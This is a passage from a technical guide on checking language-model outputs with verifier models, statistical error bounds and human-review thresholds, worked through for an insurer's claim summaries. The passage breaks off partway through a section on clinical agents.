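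Omissions are harder to catch because a claim checker examines only what the summary contains. To find them, the insurer has to start with a list of expected facts and check whether the summary includes each one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures factual recall, the share of expected facts that an answer covers, and can weight the facts by importance. The insurer's list might include the policy's status, the drivers and any injuries. A model can extract these facts from the claim file, but if it overlooks a second driver, the check won't catch a summary that also omits that driver.

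### How many errors does a second model catch?

Catch rates for model verifiers range from very poor to very good, depending on the verifier, the task and the model that made the errors. The table combines three studies from 2026.

| Verifier | Errors it checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-0.5B's errors on school mathematics | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B's errors on school mathematics | 45% |
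| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B's errors on hard mathematics | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B's errors on hard mathematics | 95% |
| Six small open models | Their own errors on medical images | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts | 38% |

The mathematics results come from *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). GPT-4o-mini caught fewer errors as the model it was checking grew larger, probably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. An insurer that upgrades its model therefore has to measure its verifier again, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

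GPT-4.1 caught nearly every error, but it rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. That implies it flagged about 15% of correct answers. At that rate, the insurer would do nearly 1,400 unnecessary reviews a month. The study's verifiers had only the problem and the proposed solution, so a verifier that can read the claim file may do better.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to check their own answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for other differences between the models. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

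Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model name a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that feature without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower with their full method than with the best method that only hid the answer. Similarly, the insurer could ask which date the police report gives for the accident, instead of asking whether the summary is correct.

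In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed work containing planted errors. It caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, so omissions are hard for a model reviewer too. Only 29% of its findings matched a planted error, though some of the rest may have been real, unplanted defects.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the insurer has two checks, and each misses 40% of the 800 wrong summaries, or 320. If their misses were independent, the second check would miss 40% of the 320 errors that got past the first, leaving 128. But errors that get past one check are often harder for another to spot. If the second check misses 70% of them, 224 remain. It then catches 96 of the 320, half the 192 it would catch if the misses were independent.

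For two checks with miss rates *m₁* and *m₂*, the share of errors that both miss is

*m₁m₂* + φ × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 0.5 in the example with 224 joint misses.

Each additional check of the same kind helps less than the one before, because the only errors left to catch are those that all the earlier checks missed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a formula for this, assuming that the chance that a check misses an error follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. The next table applies the formula to the insurer's 800 errors.

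| Number of checks | Errors all miss, independent | Errors all miss, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 320 |
| 2 | 128 | 224 |
| 3 | 51 | 179 |
| 4 | 20 | 152 |
| 5 | 8 | 134 |

With five checks, assuming independence would understate the number of missed errors about 16-fold. If some errors get past every check of this kind, the insurer will miss them however many such checks it adds. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it leads to the sensible advice that added checks should use a different model family or, better, different evidence.

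### How similar are different models' errors?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers would accept any error it shares with the model it checks.

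Judges' errors overlap too. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If two checks each missed 320 of the insurer's errors, and their misses were correlated to the same degree, both would miss the same 230 or so errors if they came from one family and about 193 if they came from two. These estimates are rough because the published correlations may include false alarms as well as misses.

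A common measure of the overlap is the effective number of votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 2.2 effective votes for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

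That result is evidence against majority voting, but disagreement between the judges still helped show which answers were more likely to be wrong. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and only 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with 28% of all majority votes. Accepting only the unanimous answers would therefore have cut the error rate among accepted answers by two thirds, but people would have had to review the other 68% of the items. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

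Judges can make the same errors even when one of them is highly confident. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On Jev's 84 most confident errors in seven rating tasks, three ordinary model judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of the confident errors that had several ratings, so some of the labels may be doubtful. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to another judge often cut costs by more than half, but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

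*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This correlation is weaker evidence of shared blind spots, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A different model is still a better verifier than the same one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set of answers. The insurer's gate, which lowers the error rate from 8% among all summaries to 3% among accepted ones, has a gain of five percentage points. In the study, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. It also shrank as the verifier's own answers became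 more similar to those of the model it checked.

Song's experiment shows how many errors two models both missed. Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the material, found 56 of the 150 planted errors when it reviewed the material in a new session. GPT-5.4 found 64. Of the 150 errors, 35 were found by both models and 65 were missed by both, more than the 54 expected if their misses were independent. Adding GPT-5.4's review to Claude's raised the number found from 56 to 85, while adding a second Claude review raised it only to 64.

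GPT-5.4's strength may explain much of that difference, because two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair. Song also relied on automatic matching of findings to planted errors and could not check Claude's reviews against the raw output.

A second model's uncertainty can find a model's errors better than the model's own uncertainty does, but this advantage can disappear when the second model is not much better at the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's uncertainty about an answer as a routing signal. In one test, OLMo-7B was right 39% of the time and Mistral-7B 66%. Mistral's best signal found OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.883, against 0.774 for OLMo's own uncertainty. For Qwen-7B, which was right 59% of the time, Mistral's best signal reached 0.703, against 0.823 for Qwen's own uncertainty.

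The insurer should therefore start with checks that use the claim file, the policy database or arithmetic. If it also uses a model as a checker, it should choose a strong model from another family and give that model the source document.

### Three ways to combine checks

The insurer can review a summary if any check flags it, review it only if all checks flag it, or use all the signals to estimate the probability that it is wrong. Suppose 224 wrong summaries get past both of its checks, as in the overlap described above. Each check also flags 10% of the 9,200 correct summaries, and 40% of the correct summaries flagged by one check are also flagged by the other.

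| Flags | Wrong summaries | Correct summaries | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 384 | 368 | 51% |
| First check only | 96 | 552 | 15% |
| Second check only | 96 | 552 | 15% |
| Neither | 224 | 7,728 | 2.8% |

The first two rules give these results, with a single check for comparison:

| Rule | Summaries reviewed | Errors missed | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1,400 | 320 | 3.7% |
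| Review if any check flags | 2,048 | 224 | 2.8% |
| Review only if both flag | 752 | 416 | 4.5% |

Reviewing every output that any check flags suits tasks where a missed error has serious consequences, but each extra check adds false alarms. Reviewing only the outputs that both checks flag keeps the review load small but misses more errors than either check alone. If the two checks' misses were independent, the first rule would miss 128 errors and the second would miss 512. Overlap between their misses raises the first number and lowers the second.

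The third way is to fit a logistic regression to labelled outputs. If *p* is the probability that a summary is wrong, the model has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + *b₂x₂* + …

where each *x* is a signal and each *b* is a weight learned from the labels. In the example, *b₀* is −3.54 and each flag adds 1.79, which reproduces the probabilities of 2.8%, 15% and 51%. Because the weights come from outputs that went through both checks, they account for the overlap. Multiplying the evidence from the two checks as though they were independent would give 76% when both flag a summary and 1.7% when neither does, so the insurer would trust the unflagged summaries too much.

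Fitting a probability doesn't add information. If staff have time for 1,400 reviews, they can read the 752 summaries with two flags and half of the 1,296 with one. Choosing that half at random would catch 480 errors, the same as using one check alone. To catch more, the insurer needs another signal that ranks the 1,296, such as the model's stated confidence or the agreement between its repeated answers. The insurer then has to choose a threshold for the combined probability.

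Pawar and colleagues compared their fitted combination, Stacked, with a fixed rule called Gated. Gated used semantic entropy when a model's repeated answers differed in meaning and a classifier based on token probabilities when they did not. Gated also needed labelled outputs, but it was best in only three of the 26 comparisons, far fewer than Stacked.

When Pawar and colleagues raised the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, their methods caught substantially more hallucinations in reading comprehension, handwritten cheques, and finance and law questions, but hardly any more in financial summaries. For the insurer, the same change would mean as many as 920 more unnecessary reviews a month.

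A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per fitted weight, so the insurer's 400 labelled summaries, with 32 errors, are enough for about three signals. The insurer should test the fitted model on summaries not used for fitting. Pawar and colleagues did this by dividing their data into five parts and testing on each part after fitting on the other four.

### Deciding whether another check earns its cost

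The insurer can start by running both checks on the 400 summaries that people have already labelled and counting how many of the 32 wrong ones neither check flags. These errors must be the model's own, because errors planted for the test may be easier or harder to detect. If both checks miss nine of the 32, the joint miss rate is 28%, but its 95% interval runs from 16% to 45%, which is too wide to show whether the checks tend to miss the same errors.

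Labelling more random summaries would narrow the interval slowly. To estimate how many more errors the new check would catch, the insurer can instead run it on the 8,600 summaries a month that the existing check accepts. In the example, it flags 648 of them. People then label a random 100 of these without knowing that the check flagged them. If 15 are wrong, the new check would catch about 97 more errors a month, with an interval of 60 to 151.

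The cost of each additional corrected error is

(extra reviews × cost per review + outputs checked × cost per check) / (extra errors caught × share corrected)

Suppose a review costs $5 and running the check costs $0.02. The monthly cost is 648 × $5 + 8,600 × $0.02 = $3,412. Staff correct 80% of the errors they see, or about 78 of the 97, so each corrected error costs about $44. Because the number of errors caught is uncertain, the cost per corrected error could be anywhere from $28 to $71. It would have been about $25 if the two checks' misses had been independent.

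Before buying the new check, the insurer should work out what the same money would achieve with its existing check. If the existing check produces a score, the insurer can lower the threshold until it flags another 648 summaries, then have people label a random 100 of those. If more than 15 are wrong, changing the threshold is the better choice.

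## Where should the acceptance threshold be set, and what can be guaranteed?

An organisation should review an output when the expected loss that review would prevent is larger than the cost of the review. This sets a threshold for each output's probability of being wrong, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among accepted outputs. To guarantee one, the organisation has to test its acceptance rule on labelled outputs. If a rule fixed in advance accepts 700 of 1,000 labelled outputs and 21 of those 700 are wrong, the test supports a claim that the error rate among accepted outputs is below 5%, but not below 4%. The claim holds only while future outputs resemble the labelled ones.

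### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a wrong summary costs the insurer $50 if it goes into use, and a review costs $2. Accepting a summary that has probability *p* of being wrong costs 50*p* dollars on average. If reviewers corrected every error, the insurer should review whenever 50*p* is more than 2, so the threshold would be 4%. Reviewers who correct only 80% of errors prevent an average loss of 40*p* dollars, which raises the threshold to 5%. In general, the insurer should review a summary if

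*p* > cost of a review / (loss per error × share of errors corrected)

The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If a review cost $5, as in the earlier example of adding a second check, the threshold would be 12.5%. For claims where an error costs $500, the threshold for a $2 review would be 0.5%. If reviewers also introduced errors into 1% of correct summaries, the 5% threshold would rise to 6.2%.

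This is Chow's rule, whose general form dates from 1970. Chow (1957) had already weighted errors, rejections and correct readings when designing a character recognition system.

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. A signal that only ranks summaries well can pick out the riskiest 30%, but it can't show whether 30% is the right share to review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. If the insurer's model is overconfident only about home claims, for example, those claims need a stricter threshold than motor claims.

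The next table shows the monthly cost of reviews and remaining errors at different thresholds. It uses the $2 cost per review and the 80% correction rate, and assumes normally distributed confidence scores that match the example workload.

| Coverage | Probability of error at the threshold | Accepted error rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 8.0% | $40,000 |
| 90% | 19.9% | 5.1% | $28,400 |
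| 80% | 11.9% | 3.8% | $24,300 |
| 70% | 8.0% | 3.0% | $22,400 |
| 56% | 5.0% | 2.2% | $21,600 |
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.9% | $21,700 |
| 30% | 2.1% | 1.1% | $23,300 |
| 0% | – | – | $28,000 |

The insurer's current gate accepts 70% of summaries. The average error rate among them is 3%, but the riskiest have an 8% probability of being wrong. Chow's rule applies to the 8%, so at these costs the insurer should review more summaries than it does now. A team that confuses the two figures and keeps accepting summaries until the average error rate reaches 5% would accept about 90% of them and pay nearly $7,000 a month more than necessary.

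The cost hardly changes between 50% and 60% coverage, so the exact threshold matters little in that range. The insurer could choose 60% to save reviewers' time, or 50% if it suspects it has underestimated the cost of an error.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the accepted error rate at every level of coverage. For the insurer, it rises from nearly zero at very low coverage to 3.0% at 70% coverage and 8.0% at full coverage. A useless signal would give a flat line at 8%. A perfect signal would keep the accepted error rate at zero up to 92% coverage, because 92% of the summaries are correct.

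The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. To calculate it, the insurer ranks labelled outputs from most to least confident, works out the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose there are five outputs and only the third and fifth are wrong. The rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the area is 0.20. If the errors were in the last two places, the area would be 0.13.

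Errors made with higher confidence add more to the area. Luo and colleagues used this weighting to train models to rank their own errors.

For the insurer, the area is about 0.024, compared with 0.08 for a useless signal and 0.003 for a perfect one. But the area is an average that includes coverage levels the insurer would never use, and a model with a lower raw error rate can have a smaller area even if it ranks its errors worse. The insurer should therefore compare two gates by their accepted error rates at the coverage it plans to use.

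### Testing one threshold

Suppose the insurer fixes its threshold, then draws 1,000 random summaries and has people label them. The gate accepts 700, of which 21 are wrong, so the observed accepted error rate is 3.0%. The insurer wants an upper limit for the true rate, so it needs a one-sided bound. The exact 95% upper bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the rate *r* that solves

P(21 or fewer errors in 700 outputs, if the true rate is *r*) = 0.05

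The solution is about 4.3%, which supports a 5% target but not a 4% target. With 700 accepted outputs, the 5% target allows up to 25 errors and the 4% target up to 19.

The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If the insurer repeated it with new random samples, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular gate meets the target, which would also depend on how good such gates usually are.

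A good gate can fail the test by bad luck. If the true accepted error rate is 3%, the gate will pass the 5% target about 84% of the time and the 4% target about 38% of the time. Smaller samples make failure more likely. With 400 labelled summaries, of which the gate accepts 280, eight errors would give a bound of 5.1%, so the gate would miss the 5% target although its observed error rate is 2.9%.

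The bound also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that ignores how rare the errors are, would give 7.6% for the same 21 errors in 700. The exact bound is lower and needs no extra labels, so the insurer has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a simple count of errors.

Both bounds assume that the labelled outputs are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. If the labelled outputs share sources, as in the earlier example of repair garages, the 700 outputs might provide only as much information as about 370 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 4.9%. If the model, the prompt or the mix of claims changes, the bound no longer applies.

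### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

The 95% bound is valid for one threshold chosen before anyone sees the labels. If the insurer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it's likely to pick one that looks good by luck.

Suppose the insurer tests 20 gates whose true accepted error rates are all just above 5%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing a test of the 5% target. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one gate passes would be about 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. Different thresholds tested on the same labels accept many of the same outputs, so the chance is lower than 64% but can still be far above 5%.

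One method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% failure probability among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each test gets 0.25%. The upper bound for 21 errors in 700 then rises from 4.3% to 5.3%, and the insurer can no longer claim to meet its 5% target.

Testing in a fixed order avoids most of that penalty. The insurer lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before it sees the labels, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The next table shows an invented result for the 1,000 labelled summaries.

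| Outputs accepted | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 600 | 14 | 2.3% | 3.6% | Pass |
| 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.3% | Pass |
| 800 | 31 | 3.9% | 5.2% | Fail, so stop |
| 900 | 46 | 5.1% | – | Not tested |

The insurer uses the threshold that accepted 700. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many thresholds follow. This argument doesn't hold if the insurer keeps testing after a threshold fails.

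The list shouldn't begin with too strict a threshold either. If the first threshold accepts fewer than 59 labelled outputs, it can't pass a 5% target even with no errors, so the procedure would stop immediately.

With a separate held-out sample, the insurer can use any method to choose a threshold. It can choose one using 500 of the labelled summaries, then test it once on the other 500. However, a smaller test is more likely to fail a gate that meets the 5% target. If the gate accepts 350 of the 500 summaries, it passes with up to ten errors. A gate with a true error rate of 3% would pass only about half the time, compared with 84% if the insurer used all 1,000 labels to test one threshold. Fixed-order testing is therefore usually the better use of a small sample, unless the insurer wants to compare several prompts or signals that have no natural order.

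The insurer can test on the held-out sample only once. If the gate fails and the insurer adjusts and retests it on the same labels, the retest becomes part of the search for a gate. Nor can the insurer certify the routing signal with labels that helped to train it. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use three samples: one to train the model and its acceptance score, one to fix the list of thresholds and the targets, and one for a single round of certification. Chatrath and colleagues also tested their clinical review policies on held-out cases.

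Yu and Liu's method certifies a minimum coverage as well as a maximum accepted error rate, because a gate can meet a strict error target by accepting almost nothing. If no threshold meets both targets, the method reports that they are infeasible. It accounts for the search over thresholds and the variability of the errors. On one image-labelling task, it certified coverage 22 percentage points higher than a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, but the simpler method did better on another.

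### Three procedures and what they guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a model, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target error rate and a permitted failure probability. The procedure ranks the labelled outputs by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate among accepted outputs is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 1,000 labelled outputs, this search takes about ten steps, so each step is allowed a tenth of the 5% failure probability, or 0.5%. At that level, the bound for 21 errors in 700 is 5.1%, so the insurer would have to accept slightly fewer summaries to meet a 5% target.

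*Learn then Test* (2021) treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to reject:

1. List the settings, which may combine several thresholds.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is above the target and calculate how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be. This probability is the p-value.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's or a fixed order, to decide which settings pass.
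4. Choose any setting that passes, for example the one with the highest coverage.

In the worked case, the p-value is about 0.7% for the 5% target and 10% for the 4% target. If the insurer tests only that threshold, it needs a p-value of at most 5%, so it can accept the threshold for the 5% target but not for the 4% target, the same conclusion as with the upper bound. Learn then Test also works when a policy has several thresholds, such as one for each model in a chain.

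Both procedures guarantee that the chosen gate's true error rate is at or below the target with at least the stated probability, usually 90% or 95%. The probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample. Neither procedure requires a good model or a calibrated confidence score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as possible regardless of the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. If the signal is poor, however, the insurer gets low coverage or no certified threshold.

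Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. It controls the average loss on a new output, where the average also covers all the labelled samples the insurer might have drawn. Suppose the loss is 1 if the gate accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. The insurer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(accepted errors in the labelled sample + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

where *n* is the number of labelled outputs, including those the gate sends to review. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is an accepted error. With 1,000 labelled outputs and a 3% target, the gate may accept up to 29 errors.

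The calculation requires outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next output could equally well have been one of the labelled ones. The guarantee covers only the average rate across all possible labelled samples, so it includes no failure probability. A 5% guarantee would still hold if half of those samples led to a gate with a rate of 4% and the other half to one with a rate of 6%. An insurer that calibrates once cannot know which of these rates its gate has.

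### All outputs, accepted outputs and subgroups

A guarantee that limits accepted errors as a share of all outputs can hold even when many of the accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a badly overconfident signal leads the insurer's gate to accept only 1,000 of 10,000 summaries, and 300 of the accepted summaries are wrong. Those errors make up 3% of all summaries, so the gate meets a 3% target, but 30% of the summaries that nobody reviews are wrong. Even at the insurer's usual 70% coverage, a 5% limit over all outputs allows up to 7.1% of accepted summaries to be wrong.

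The rate over all outputs, which equals coverage × accepted error rate, is still useful as the first term in the formula for the residual error rate. An insurer that wants to limit the total number of errors in use can control this term, then add the errors that reviewers miss to get the total. But if it promises customers or a regulator that unreviewed summaries are at least 95% correct, it has to control the accepted error rate.

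Conformal risk control works when accepted errors are measured as a share of all outputs, because tightening the threshold can remove accepted errors but never add them. But the error rate among accepted outputs rises if the outputs that a stricter threshold removes are wrong less often than the ones it keeps. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold tightens.

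Angelopoulos solves this by measuring how much the chosen threshold depends on any single labelled output. If removing one output barely changes the threshold, a small correction to the target is enough. Resampling the labelled data gives an estimate of that correction, though the paper doesn't prove the estimate is always valid. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits the excess error from searching a list of thresholds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the labelled sample grows.

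Angelopoulos tested the correction on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. The estimated correction was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, it raised average accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above it. Learn then Test, set to a 10% failure probability, gives a stronger guarantee, but it accepted fewer predictions and was more accurate than the target required.

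A guarantee on accepted outputs can hold overall even if one subgroup has a high error rate. For example, the 700 accepted summaries in the worked case might cover 600 motor claims and 100 home claims.

| Claim type | Accepted | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Home | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| All | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The insurer meets its 5% target overall, but not for home claims. It could review all home claims, or give them their own threshold and test it on a separate sample of home claims.

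Guaranteeing an error rate for every subgroup takes many more labels. If the insurer has ten claim types and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of them, each type needs at least 104 labeled accepted outputs, with no errors, to support a 5% error-rate target. If the true error rate is 3%, each type would need more than 700 labeled outputs to have a good chance of passing. The insurer should therefore choose a few subgroups where errors are costly or likely, and name them before looking at the labels.

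Angelopoulos also gives a method for correcting predictions in several overlapping groups at once. With 1,000 labelled records, it brought average predictions of reoffending in Broward County, Florida, close to the actual rates for each of three racial groups and both sexes. The guarantee is weaker for rarer groups, and it covers average predictions rather than errors among accepted outputs. An insurer could still use the method to correct its predicted error probabilities by claim type before applying Chow's rule.

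### "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-order testing to language models that judge which of two texts is better. A judgment is an error if it disagrees with the human choice. The system starts with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and passes the comparison to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if the previous model isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no answer. To measure a model's confidence, the system has it judge the same comparison up to five times, with different examples of human choices in the prompt, and averages the probabilities the model gives to each option.

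The team set the thresholds using 500 labelled comparisons and a permitted failure probability of 10%, then measured agreement with humans on the remaining data. It repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The table shows how many splits met the target, which was 90% agreement on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and 85% on Chatbot Arena.

| Rule | TL;DR coverage | Splits that met 90% | Arena coverage | Splits that met 85% |
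|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accept everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trust its stated probability | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, observed rate meets the target | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, fixed-order test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The fixed-order test missed its target in 9.2% of splits on TL;DR and 9.0% on Chatbot Arena, within the permitted 10%. Choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target, without calculating an upper bound, missed the target about half the time (third row). On TL;DR, the fixed-order test's coverage was only two percentage points lower. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the last row also uses two extra models.

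Repeating the question five times added little. With a single answer per model, coverage on Chatbot Arena fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%, 90.3% of splits still met the target, and the cost fell by more than three quarters. The guarantee also held in more than 90% of splits when the team set the thresholds on comparisons of some models' outputs and tested them on comparisons of others'. That is encouraging, but it tests only one way that new data can differ from the data used to set the thresholds.

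### LEC

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, argue that upper bounds are too cautious and aim for an average guarantee on accepted outputs. Their rule accepts the loosest threshold for which

accepted errors + 1 ≤ target × number of accepted outputs

With a 5% target and 700 accepted outputs, LEC allows 34 errors, while the exact 95% bound allows 25. In the insurer's fixed-order example, LEC would also pass the threshold that accepted 800 outputs with 31 errors, because LEC allows 39 errors in 800 outputs.

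Wang and colleagues tested eight open models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They used half of each dataset for calibration, about 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and 4,000 from TriviaQA, and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With a 5% target, LEC accepted 20.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on CommonsenseQA and 50.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's. On TriviaQA, it accepted 71.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers, compared with 62.4% for the exact 95% bound. Hoeffding's bound gave no threshold that met the target, and for Vicuna-7B none of the three methods did.

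OpenChat-3.5 averaged an accepted error rate of 4.97% on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 9.87% on TriviaQA with a 10% target, compared with 8.78% for the exact bound. Because these averages are so close to the targets, many individual splits probably missed them. If OpenChat's results were spread evenly around 4.97%, nearly half were above 5%. LEC's rule differs by only one error from the rule that missed its target about half the time in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

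Even the average guarantee doesn't hold for every signal. Suppose a model's raw error rate is 6% and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Any gate based on that confidence will have an accepted error rate of 6%, so no threshold meets a 5% target. But LEC will still return a threshold whenever the 20 most confident labelled outputs are all correct, which happens 29% of the time, and it may return one in other cases too. The true accepted error rate is 6% each time it does, so the average is also 6%.

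The proof of LEC's guarantee uses an argument from conformal risk control that treats the new output as though it had helped to set the threshold. That step isn't valid in general for a rate that can either rise or fall as the threshold changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the signals were informative and the samples were large, so the problem had little visible effect. With the useless signal, a fixed-order test at the 95% level would wrongly certify a threshold at most 5% of the time.

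LEC can also set thresholds for two models in sequence. With a target error rate of 5% on CommonsenseQA, sending Qwen2.5-3B's uncertain answers to LLaMA-3.1-8B raised coverage from 20.3% to 33.9%. LLaMA alone would have reached 33.4%, so the main benefit of using both was that the smaller model handled about half the accepted answers. Setting each model's threshold separately didn't reliably keep the combined error rate below the target. The second model receives only the questions the first was uncertain about, so its error rate on all questions is a poor guide to its error rate on these. An operator with several models therefore has to test the whole sequence.

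LEC's higher coverage suits an operator that recalibrates often and cares about the average over many gates. The insurer calibrates one gate and uses it for months, so a threshold that is too loose will let through too many errors every month. The insurer should use the exact upper bound, with either a fixed order or a held-out sample, and accept the lower coverage.

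## How much human review does a reliability target require, and which outputs come first?

To cut its error rate from 8% to 4%, the insurer would have to review about 21% of its summaries. To reach 2%, it would have to review about 63%. Even full review would leave 1.6% of summaries wrong, because staff miss a fifth of the errors. If staff can't read that many summaries, they should start with the ones where a review prevents the largest expected loss for the time it takes, which are often not the ones most likely to be wrong.

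### From a target to a review rate

If reviewers correct a fixed share of the errors they see and add none, the target determines the catch rate that the gate needs:

required catch rate = (1 − target error rate / raw error rate) / share of errors corrected

For a 4% target, the insurer needs a catch rate of (1 − 4/8) / 0.80 = 62.5%, and for a 2% target it needs 93.75%. A 1% target would need a catch rate above 100%, so the insurer could reach it only with a better model or better reviewers.

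The number of summaries staff must read to reach that catch rate depends on the routing signal. The next table again assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong summaries follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC of the signal | Review needed for a 4% error rate | Review needed for a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 80% |
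| 0.8 | 23% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 43% |

Raising the AUROC from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the insurer's monthly reviews by about 2,500 at the 4% target and by more than 3,500 at the 2% target. Even at 0.9, staff would have to read 43% of summaries to reach the 2% target, because the last few errors look much like correct summaries.

### Sixteen clinical agents and a 76% target

In the clinical-audit study by Chatrath and colleagues, published in September 2026, each of the 16 agents answered all 750 cases with yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (missing data or medical ambiguity). Each agent's stated confidence served as the routing signal.

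The team randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, it chose the threshold for each agent that required the least review while still reaching a target accuracy for the agent and reviewers combined. It then tested that threshold once on the second half. The team calculated combined accuracy from the measured accuracy of the accepted answers and an assumption that 90% of the cases sent to review would end with the right answer. No clinician reviewed any cases for the study.

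An agent qualified at the 76% target only if the 95% lower bound on its combined accuracy was at least 76%. The bound allows for chance variation in the accepted answers but treats the 90% as certain. As a safety margin, the team required each threshold to reach 81% on the first half.

The table shows seven of the agents. The figures for accuracy alone and AUROC come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

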